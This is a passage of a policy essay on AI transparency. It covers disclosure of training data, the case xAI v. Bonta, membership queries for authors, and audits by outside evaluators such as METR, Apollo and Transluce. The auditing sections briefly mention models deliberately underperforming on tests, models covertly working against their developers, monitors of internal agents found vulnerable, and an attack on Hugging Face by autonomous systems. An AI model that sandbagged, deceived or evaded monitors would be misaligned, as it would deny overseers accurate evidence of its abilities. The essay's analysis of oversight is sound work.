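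Rudin, however, proposes replacing the opaque model instead of testing it harder. She disputes the common belief that accuracy requires complexity, at least where the data consists of meaningful columns like age or income. In one example, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. Simple rules also let people catch mistakes in the inputs. Someone who can see that their past offences raised their score can check whether the court had the right number, which validating the model on other people would not reveal.

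Whether Rudin or London is right about a given system depends largely on how much accuracy the simple model gives up, which can be measured. If it gives up none, London's worry about sacrificing patients for the sake of an explanation no longer applies. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces an opaque model for high-stakes decisions should at least report how well interpretable ones perform. For the credit assistant, a points score built on income, debts and repayment history might predict default as well as a language model does, but no readable set of rules could summarise an applicant's documents or draft the letter. The lender could use the points score for the decision and the language model for the writing. It would then need less evidence about the language model's internals, because that model would no longer determine who is refused.

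### What disclosure costs

There is little reason to excuse a gap in disclosure unless disclosure has drawbacks. Companies cite four main ones, which apply more to some layers than to others.

Trade secrets matter most for training data. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, and that its owner has taken steps to protect. xAI claims the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning and refining them, as trade secrets. A rival that learned of a useful source it had overlooked could acquire the data. Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary gives away anything so valuable. A company with a new way of filtering data can disclose that it filters its data without describing the method. If a law binds every developer, each also learns something about its rivals, so the net loss falls mainly on whoever has the most unusual data.

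The security risk of disclosure depends on how much detail the developer gives. Published weights let anyone run a model without the developer's safeguards, and a full account of a dangerous-capability test could show an attacker which attempts succeeded. Saying only that the developer ran such a test and what it concluded is much less risky. Naming a training data source may show an attacker where to plant text, but it also lets outside researchers look for text that someone has already planted.

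Testers have a good reason to keep their questions secret, at least until they retire the test. Published questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then rise without a matching gain in ability. Developers may also deliberately tune a model to a known test. These risks don't justify withholding the method, the number of questions or the results.

A developer that names its training data may also give evidence to people who want to sue it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors accused it of downloading pirated copies of their books. Defending even a lawful use in court is expensive. But this legal risk is a weak reason for the public to accept less disclosure, because one purpose of disclosure is to let authors find out when their work was used unlawfully.

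### xAI v. Bonta

A court in California has weighed several of these points. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it posted a brief summary of its training data that it said revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the state from enforcing the law against it during the case.

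xAI made three constitutional claims. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and the US Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. xAI argued that forced publication destroys a secret entirely, which would make AB 2013 an outright taking. Failing that, it called the law a regulatory taking, meaning a rule that damages property so badly that the state has to pay. Courts decide such claims by weighing the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. xAI said it had begun investing in early 2023, before any legislator had proposed the law, and had expected its secrets to stay protected.

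In its free-speech claim, xAI argued that AB 2013 forces it to say things it would rather not say. It asked the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which a court upholds a law only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. xAI relied on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied that standard to a law requiring social-media companies to report on their content-moderation policies. In its fallback argument, xAI presented test reports as a substitute for disclosing training data. It said that even under a less strict standard, the law requires more than it needs to, because test reports inform consumers better than lists of data do.

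Finally, xAI called the law too vague to follow because it does not define "dataset" and a company cannot tell whether a "high-level summary" should run to 100 words or 100 pages.

California replied that xAI had no standing to sue and that AB 2013 regulates only commercial speech, which gets less protection. The legislature's stated aim was to let Californians make informed decisions about the AI systems they buy and use, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports.

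Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. The judge found that xAI had standing, because it had complied only in part and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it, but that its trade-secret claim was too general. According to PPC Land, xAI had conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". The law firm Jones Walker notes that the order leaves the claim open if xAI can build a better record, but also that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their disclosures without apparent difficulty.

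On free speech, Judge Bernal held that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech because it gives people information about a product they might use. He applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. In the order, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data. Someone who wants medical answers, for instance, might reasonably ask whether a model was trained on medical data.

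This answers xAI's argument from purpose directly but incompletely, because a person with a medical question might still learn more from a good test of the model's medical knowledge than from a line in a data summary. The judge accepted that the litigation might yet show that the summaries have little value for important decisions, or that the law goes further than it needs to. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech, but to get an injunction it had to show that it was likely to win. On vagueness, the judge noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" in its own complaint without any trouble.

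xAI's claims are also in some tension. In its motion, xAI calls datasets the "linchpin" of a model's success and says that rivals could use details about them to copy its products. It also says that the same details give consumers no meaningful information. Both claims can be true if only experts can interpret the details. But as Hattingh notes, researchers and journalists can interpret them and tell consumers what they find.

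xAI appealed in the spring, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California's July brief described the required information as "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). It also argued that transparency for the public was "an important governmental interest", in the words quoted by Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

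The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, is among California's supporters. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises its brief, which argues that courts should review laws less strictly when they help accurate information about commercial products to circulate. The institute argues that AB 2013 passes this review because it informs users and does not appear to burden xAI's own speech unduly. The brief also refers to people deciding "as both consumers and citizens". That purpose is wider than choosing the best chatbot, and test scores serve it less well.

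The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), and the law remains enforceable in the meantime.

### What the climate ruling may mean for AI disclosure

Nine days before that hearing, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a divided panel of the same court ruled on two California climate disclosure laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 covers emissions from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers all other emissions along its chain of suppliers and customers. SB 261 requires reports on the financial risks climate change poses to a company.

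The Ninth Circuit majority let Scope 1 and 2 reporting continue. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority treated these reports as commercial speech because they disclose facts about a company's own operations and bear on investors' decisions. Scope 3 reporting, which concerns the conduct of third parties, probably fails strict scrutiny, as does SB 261. The challengers were seeking a preliminary injunction, so the court decided only who is likely to win, and further review is possible.

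If the panel in xAI's case reasons the same way, most of AB 2013 looks fairly safe, because it covers the developer's own operations, such as when it collected its data and whether it paid for or cleaned it. The items on owners and copyright are more open to challenge. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) says that Scope 3 was a problem partly because companies would have to collect figures from others or rely on estimates. A developer that has scraped millions of web pages may also have to guess who owns them. Still, the developer chose to train on those pages, whereas a manufacturer does not run its suppliers' factories.

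The standard of scrutiny also affects how much xAI's model cards would help it in court. When the majority applied strict scrutiny to Scope 3, it counted voluntary reporting and state estimates as less burdensome alternatives. A developer that already publishes test results could present them as such an alternative. Under intermediate scrutiny, the court was less receptive to alternatives and rejected the suggestion that California should have estimated Scope 1 and 2 emissions itself.

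Evidence mattered under either standard. The court credited studies finding that mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%, but it rejected the state's further claim that it was preventing misleading speech, because the record did not support it. California would have a stronger case for AB 2013 if it could show that people who read a data summary choose differently or better than people who see only test results. An experiment could test both this and xAI's main argument about consumers.

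The ruling may leave laws about evaluations more open to free speech challenges than laws about training data. Hattingh did expect California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to be safer than AB 2013 from challenges like xAI's, because they protect trade secrets and aim to prevent catastrophes. But according to Morrison Foerster, SB 261 failed partly because it makes companies predict uncertain future conditions and express value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject. SB 53 also makes large developers publish predictions about a disputed subject, in their assessments of catastrophic risk. California could reply that these assessments concern the developer's own product and often describe tests it has run. If that reply failed, a state could more easily compel a list of datasets than a judgement about what a model might do, and it could not count on mandatory risk assessments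 to make up for missing information elsewhere.

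## The view that each layer is owed separately

The view that each layer is owed separately starts from cases like that of an author who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book. Even if xAI is right that test reports help consumers more than data summaries do, she is not asking as a consumer, and test reports do not answer her question. On this view, a developer owes information to particular people for particular reasons, so telling a regulator more than it needs does not settle what the developer owes the author.

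Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) give this view its most detailed support in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. For each commonly stated aim of training-data transparency, they worked out the least disclosure that would achieve it. Even within this single layer, one kind of disclosure often cannot replace another.

### Five levels of data disclosure

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures by what the developer hands over:

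- A dataset description covers the contents, such as the amount of data, the kinds of sources, whether there is personal or copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned it.
- Supply-chain information covers how the data reached the developer: who collected it and when, whether people consented, what licences and contracts applied, and how much the people who labelled it earned.
- A membership query lets someone submit a document, such as a book or a web page, and get a yes or no on whether the training data includes it.
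- Partial access provides a sample of the data, or the instructions the developer used to generate synthetic data.
- Full access provides the entire dataset.

Someone with full access to the dataset, the most generous disclosure on this list, could describe it, search it and take samples from it. They would still lack much of the supply-chain information, because a file of training texts does not contain the contracts or the wages of the people who labelled them.

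The table gives five of the matches that Shen and colleagues made between purposes and disclosures.

| Purpose | Least data disclosure that would serve it | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing AI products whose developers used no personal data | Dataset description | Individual users have no thorough way to check |
| Finding out whether a developer trained on one's own copyrighted work | Membership query | By searching the training data itself |
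| Establishing that the developer complied with copyright and licensing law | Supply-chain information | Regulators may have to rely on complaints from owners |
| Judging whether the data represents the population | A large random sample, or full access | By testing whether the developer really trained on the data it supplied |
| Making sure that no forced or child labour went into the data | Supply-chain information | Regulators may have to rely on complaints |

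Laws often have broader aims than their required disclosures can achieve, a problem Shen and colleagues call the specification gap. Legislators hoped California's AB 2013, for example, would help with bias, false outputs, privacy and copyright. When opponents objected that the bill was vague and threatened trade secrets, legislators kept these aims but reduced the required "description" of the data to a "high-level summary" and accepted ranges in place of exact numbers.

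The EU's public summary of training data has a similar problem. The European Commission wants it to help copyright holders enforce their rights, support data protection, let businesses judge how diverse the data is, assist researchers and make markets more competitive. But developers do not have to identify individual works, because the Commission thinks that would go beyond a "summary". The Commission does treat the duties as separate for personal data, stating that the summary does not replace what developers must tell people under data-protection law.

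### One author and one book

Suppose the author's novel has never been legally available online, but pirated copies circulate. She starts with the EU summary, which might list a large public collection of books or a well-known pirate site. That would be a strong hint, but she still couldn't tell whether the developer used her novel. If the developer got the novel in a private dataset from a third party, it has to name that dataset only if the dataset's use is already publicly known. Otherwise a general description is enough.

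The European Commission also recommends that developers answer questions about websites missing from the summary, but this covers works that rightsholders put on a particular site themselves, which she never did. The AI Office will not investigate for her either. Under *Recital 108* of the AI Act's preamble, the office should check that a developer has a copyright policy and has published a summary, without assessing the training data work by work.

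The summary may be more useful to a news site. The European Commission requires developers to name their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and to say when they collected the data. The site could compare these details with its own server logs.

California's rules would help the author less, because developers can answer in general terms. Shen and colleagues quote Google's statement under AB 2013 that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright".

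She can't learn from the other layers whether her novel was in the training data. An architecture diagram would look the same either way, and a safety test measures things like whether the model will help someone build a weapon. She could try to make the model recite the novel. That approach worked in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, where a court found that a model had memorised song lyrics after someone prompted it to produce them. But a model may be unable to recite a book it was trained on, and statistical tests for whether a text was in the training data also have limits.

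A membership query would answer her question. Shen and colleagues, discussing personal data, write that no current policy mandates such queries, and they say creators need the same level of access for copyright. A later survey supports them. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, examined 40 laws, court decisions and policy documents and found none that creates a general duty for a developer to acknowledge to authors that it trained on their works. Kochetkov was the only person who classified the documents, which makes the finer comparisons between countries less certain, but it is fairly easy to check whether a duty exists.

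In a survey for the UK government's impact assessment, 63% of artists were unsure whether developers had used their work for AI training, and 22% reported that developers had. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026) says that a copyright holder can find out only by filing a lawsuit, which many artists cannot afford. Little-known artists face a further difficulty because similarity between an artist's picture and a model's output does not prove copying. Without direct proof, the artist also needs evidence that the developer had access to the picture, which is close to what the artist was trying to find out.

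### California's attempt at a membership query

AB 412, the bill the committee was analysing, would have required something close to a membership query. A copyright owner would prove their identity and submit a work's registration number. The developer would have 30 days to search its training datasets and other relevant records and return a list of the owner's works it had used. The search would have to recognise excerpts and copies in other file formats. An owner who got no proper answer would have to give the developer 30 days to correct the failure before suing for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater.

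The California Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB412*). It then stalled in a Senate committee, which held it on 13 August 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 412*). Two bills in the US Congress have similar aims. According to Kochetkov, the TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena records identifying their works, and the CLEAR Act would require a notice for each work in a public database. In March 2026, the European Parliament called for an itemised list of the protected works used in training in a non-binding resolution.

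Learning that her novel was used for training would still not tell the author whether she had a legal claim. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that downloading pirated copies to keep was not. Other courts may decide differently, but under that ruling the author would need to know where the developer got her novel, which is supply-chain information. Even a truthful answer that her novel was not used for training could mislead her, because Anthropic kept some books that it never trained on.

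The person who needs the information also has to be able to request it. AB 412 would have given answers to the owners of registered works, but many authors have transferred their copyright to a publisher and would have had to persuade the publisher to ask. A single "duty to copyright holders" can therefore cover people with different needs.

### How far the argument reaches

The author's case shows that some purposes need a particular kind of disclosure, but not that every developer owes full information at every layer. Shen and colleagues began with aims that people already attach to training data and asked which data disclosures would achieve them. In their table, they do not compare those disclosures with other evidence, such as tests of the finished model.

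Other evidence would serve some of their aims better. They acknowledge that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, partly because a developer can give more weight to examples from under-represented groups. The lender can therefore rely on its matched-pair test. The table lists information about data sources and collection for someone who wants to know whether a model's predictions are reliable for people like them, but test results for similar people would be more direct evidence.

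Energy use is another example. A direct report of the energy consumed, which the AI Act already requires in the technical file, would be more useful than a better description of the data. Shen and colleagues suggest that dataset size could give a rough idea of the computing power, and so the environmental impact, of training a model. But developers train many versions and may release only the last one, so this estimate could miss the energy used to train the others.

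The case for a separate duty is much stronger for questions about the developer's conduct than for questions about the model's behaviour, because the developer and its suppliers hold most of the evidence about conduct. Tests can show how a model treats loan applicants, but, as Shen and colleagues point out, querying a model cannot establish whether people consented to the use of their data or whether the developer told the truth about what it paid its data workers.

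What the author needs also depends on her goal. Kochetkov proposes that developers record every work they use and let a qualified outsider audit the record, while authors see only aggregate information, which would protect confidential details. Collecting societies, which license works on behalf of many creators, would charge developers and pass a guaranteed share to authors. That might satisfy an author who mainly wants to be paid, but if she wanted to sue over a pirated copy, she would still need to know whether her own book was used.

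### Does this mean too much paperwork?

Separate duties could become expensive, especially for small companies. Brookings' *The problems with California's pending AI copyright legislation* (2025) warned that AB 412 could expose startups to lawsuits they could not afford to defend, and that other states might pass similar laws with different wording. Business groups opposed the bill, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, and Creative Commons, which writes licences for sharing work freely.

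But separate duties do not always require separate documents. The EU's documentation form, for example, serves both regulators and companies building on the model. Under the EU's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), the developer prepares further information only when those companies request what they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and normally has to answer within 14 days. A company that becomes the provider of a model by modifying someone else's has to document only its modification.

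This reply works less well for membership queries, because the developer has to build a way to search an enormous dataset and decide what counts as a match. The training data might contain a translation of the novel, or a few paragraphs quoted in a review. Shen and colleagues warn that a search for identical text can miss paraphrases, translations and even copies with typing errors. They add that answering queries is costly and could reveal how a developer builds its training data.

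AB 412 limited some of these problems. An owner would have to prove their identity and could normally make only one request per model each quarter, though it could cover many works. These limits would make it harder for a rival to map the whole dataset. Models trained only on public datasets or on properly licensed material were exempt. The bill covered only certain old sound recordings and works registered, preregistered or indexed with the US Copyright Office, although opponents complained that anyone who comments on a web page could become a plaintiff. Brookings was criticising an earlier version, which required developers to identify and document, before anyone asked, the protected works they had used. A trial with a few thousand registered books could show how much a search on request costs and how often it gives the wrong answer.

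Brookings also argues that the bill is unnecessary however the courts rule on fair use, because owners have nothing to enforce if training is fair use and can already sue if it is infringement. The first half of this argument leaves out cases like *Bartz*, where the outcome depended on how the developer obtained the books. Brookings concedes that owners who can sue would still need a way to find out whether a developer had used their work, though it would prefer a federal solution. An owner who wants to negotiate a licence instead of suing would need the same information.

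### Disclosures that nobody uses

The other main objection is that a disclosure doesn't protect people unless someone uses it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that American home-loan borrowers can face 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and do not stop predatory lending. Mei and colleagues likewise warn that too much information about an AI system can overload people and reduce their trust in it. Even a reader who understands a data summary may have no better product to choose, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can.

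Companies can also comply in ways that make a disclosure less useful. After the United States required food labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company was less likely to face a penalty for over-reporting sesame than for omitting it. A developer can similarly state that its training data may include copyrighted works, personal information and almost everything else.

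These objections are good ones against long documents for the general public, but weaker against a membership query, because the person who gets the answer asked for it and has a use for it. Even if only a few hundred authors asked, each could use the answer to decide whether to seek a licence or take legal advice. A public document can also still be useful when few ordinary people read it, since journalists and researchers can pass on what they find.

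The objection holds for summaries so vague that even an expert can't use them. Requiring more of these as separate duties would add to developers' work without answering authors' questions. Shen and colleagues recommend that legislators choose a clear aim for each disclosure and accept that disclosure is the wrong tool for some aims.

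## The view that outside checking matters more than disclosure

A developer writes its own system card, training-data summary and safety framework. Readers usually can't tell whether a reported test was fair, whether the developer left out other tests it ran, or whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. Another document from the developer would not help much. Some researchers would therefore put more effort into outside checking, in which qualified people see the confidential material, test the developer's claims against it and publish their conclusions.

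### Why published documents may not be enough

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for this view in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They start with a conflict of interest. The company that wants to release a model quickly also decides whether its tests justify the release, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow the tests or sign off early. Some of the relevant facts should also stay confidential, and many of the rest mean little to a non-specialist, such as a loan applicant given a developer's training logs.

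People who hold this view expect published information to become less useful over time. Companies may keep their most dangerous models for internal use, where the public cannot test them, and publish less about their safeguards to avoid helping people break them. A more capable model might also deliberately perform badly on a test, which would make its outputs a poorer guide to what it can do.

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests at that stage could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where it runs a model, and testing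 the finished model does not reveal these.

Outsiders with access have already found things that ordinary readers probably could not. The nonprofit evaluator METR lists two three-week exercises from 2026 in which its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and publicly disagreed with part of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

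Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing* (2016), dispute the assumption that looking inside a system is enough, even for an expert, to understand it and then hold someone to account. They list ten limits of transparency. For example, disclosure may change nothing if the people it exposes have no reason to care, and a company can release so much material that the important part gets lost. They would examine the people, institutions and software together, not only the code.

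Ananny and Crawford's argument only partly supports auditing, because an auditor who sees everything but cannot make the company change anything can't hold it to account either.

### What an audit would involve

Brundage and colleagues describe an audit of a frontier developer as verification and evaluation by an independent third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information". Verification confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. They use "evaluation" broadly, to mean measuring the company's systems and practices and comparing them with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They designed the scheme for models with closed weights, and only part of it suits open-weight models.

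The audit should cover the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one model can still mislead. A company might have a well-controlled public chatbot and a riskier internal version that nobody examined, or it might relax a filter soon after the audit. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, as when a model gains access to new tools. Safeguards on a product also offer little protection if a thief can copy the model's weights from a poorly secured server. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse when those assumptions stop being true.

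They define four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | What the audit can establish | Feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, the option of switching filters off, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Some mistakes concerning one system | Yes, after early pilots |
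| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals, samples of training logs and data, records of computing use, interviews across the company | Some mistakes concerning the company more widely | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, detailed logs, authority to examine any area of concern | Subtler mistakes, with some protection against deception | No |
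| 4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Whether the company is seriously deceiving the auditor | No |

At the second level, auditors would rerun a sample of the company's own tests to see whether it ran them as described. They would also develop a statistical signature of the model they examined, to check that customers were getting the same one. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

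The case for auditing begins with the worry that companies cannot be trusted to check their own work, but auditors at the two feasible levels still rely on much of what the company tells them. They can catch errors but are less likely to catch fraud. An audit at the first level is better evidence than a system card alone, but it cannot rule out that the company lied to the auditor.

The proposal also leaves out several people discussed earlier. It covers four risks, which are misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI, but it does not cover copyright. An auditor with samples of the training data might come across the author's novel, but would have no duty to look for it or tell her. The proposal also excludes companies that only deploy other people's models, so nobody would audit the lender, although Brundage and colleagues say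 that high-risk uses need their own assessments.

### Auditors in other industries

Companies can let outsiders examine their secrets without publishing them, as some already do in other industries. Financial auditors read confidential accounts and issue an opinion that investors use. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, to certify their goods because buyers avoid uncertified ones. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their computer systems, then work with them on repairs. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to search for unexpected failures, as penetration testers do, instead of following a checklist.

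The same industries have had serious failures. Brundage and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on a system that let the manufacturer do too much of its own certification. The energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard collapsed despite having auditors. The paper also warns about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Financial auditing has an "expectations gap" as well, in which the public tends to think an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less. The gap could be wider for AI, because few people will know the difference between a first-level and a third-level audit.

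The comparison with financial auditing is weakest on standards. A financial auditor checks figures against accounting rules that took decades to develop. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report tests of their models' behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. An auditor could confirm that a company ran a test as described without knowing whether the result means the model is safe.

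### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators with employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team, from METR, on 15 October. The company gives a reason similar to that of Brundage and colleagues: it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

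OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo is investigating whether models covertly work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems like deception, and Goodfire is analysing model internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

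The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest published terms.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| What the assessor may see | Internal tools, with "employee-like" access | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, over four months | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents, over six weeks |
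| Who publishes | METR, with no company veto | Apollo Research, in two reports | Transluce, but nothing on models that OpenAI keeps internal |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, for non-public information | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |
| What the assessor may reveal about redactions | Whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

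Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings. Even so, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

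OpenAI's terms are narrower, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but cannot publish results about it. This ban on publishing matters because some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses only internally. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access and will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings.

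Assessors' access to staff is also disputed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let Apollo publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

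These terms still give assessors more freedom than some earlier ones did. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and one contract extract in that post treats the terms of the agreement as confidential too. Assessors can now explain what they were unable to see, so readers can discount their conclusions accordingly. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors include time for the company to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but is harder to justify for a finding that the company's tests are poor.

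Transluce's pilot resembles a first-level audit under the standards of Brundage and colleagues. Apollo's has some features of the second level, including access to training data and several months on site. METR's access at Anthropic may go further, but none of the three organisations has the authority to examine whatever it likes.

### "Trust but verify"

Many supporters of outside checking also want more disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, proposed an approach called "trust but verify". It recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, and called for independent assessment and legal protection for outside researchers and whistleblowers. California's SB 53 followed that autumn. Singer and colleagues used "trust but verify" as the title of their November 2026 report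 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They treat companies' disclosures and government's power to check them as two halves of one policy, and conclude that California needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators.

Disclosure and outside checking depend on each other in practice. Suppose a developer publishes a framework promising to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons before staff use it internally. An auditor then has a specific commitment to check. Outsiders can also see what the company has not promised, and complain if the auditor ignores a breach. If the framework were secret, the auditor could report that the company had followed its policy, but nobody else would know whether the policy was any good. If the framework were public but nobody checked whether the company followed it, the company could quietly break it.

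Brundage and colleagues accept much of this. They think companies should publish more than they do, and they present auditing as an addition to regulation. The disagreement is about what to prioritize when time and money are short. Illinois requires independent audits and California does not, so comparing the two states over the next few years could show whether compulsory audits uncover problems that published frameworks miss. However, many companies will be subject to both laws.

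### Too few auditors, too close to the companies

METR is an assessor for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it ran a pilot in early 2026 that also included Google and Meta. An evaluator that works with several companies can compare them and notice when one lags behind. But if METR consistently misses a type of problem, the same mistake could appear in reports on several leading developers. Money may ease the shortage of qualified auditors, and METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments in August 2026. Training people who understand both frontier models and auditing will take longer. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and letting specialists work in teams.

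More auditors would also mean more people with access to secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Auditors who hold training logs or unreleased models would be more tempting targets, so companies have a legitimate reason to insist that audits take place on company equipment and premises.

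An outside evaluator's dependence on the company it checks is a harder problem. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, a power banks do not have over their supervisors.

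METR says it is funded by donations, which partly answers this concern, though companies give it model access and free use. Transluce likewise takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. But an evaluator that refuses a company's money still needs the company's permission to examine its systems, and a harsh report could lead the company to deny access next time. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that this risk has not stopped it from criticizing companies. However, one disagreement about a fairly technical threshold does not show what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop training a model.

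A legal right of access would deal with this more directly than better conduct by either side. The European Commission already has one under Article 92 of the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditors because governments struggle to recruit enough specialists, but they want a public body to oversee those auditors, as an American board does for the auditors of listed companies. They also recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. The many people who wrote the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose organisations would gain work from the policy. Their expertise makes the proposal worth reading, but someone else should decide who qualifies as an auditor.

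### Trusting a conclusion that nobody else can inspect

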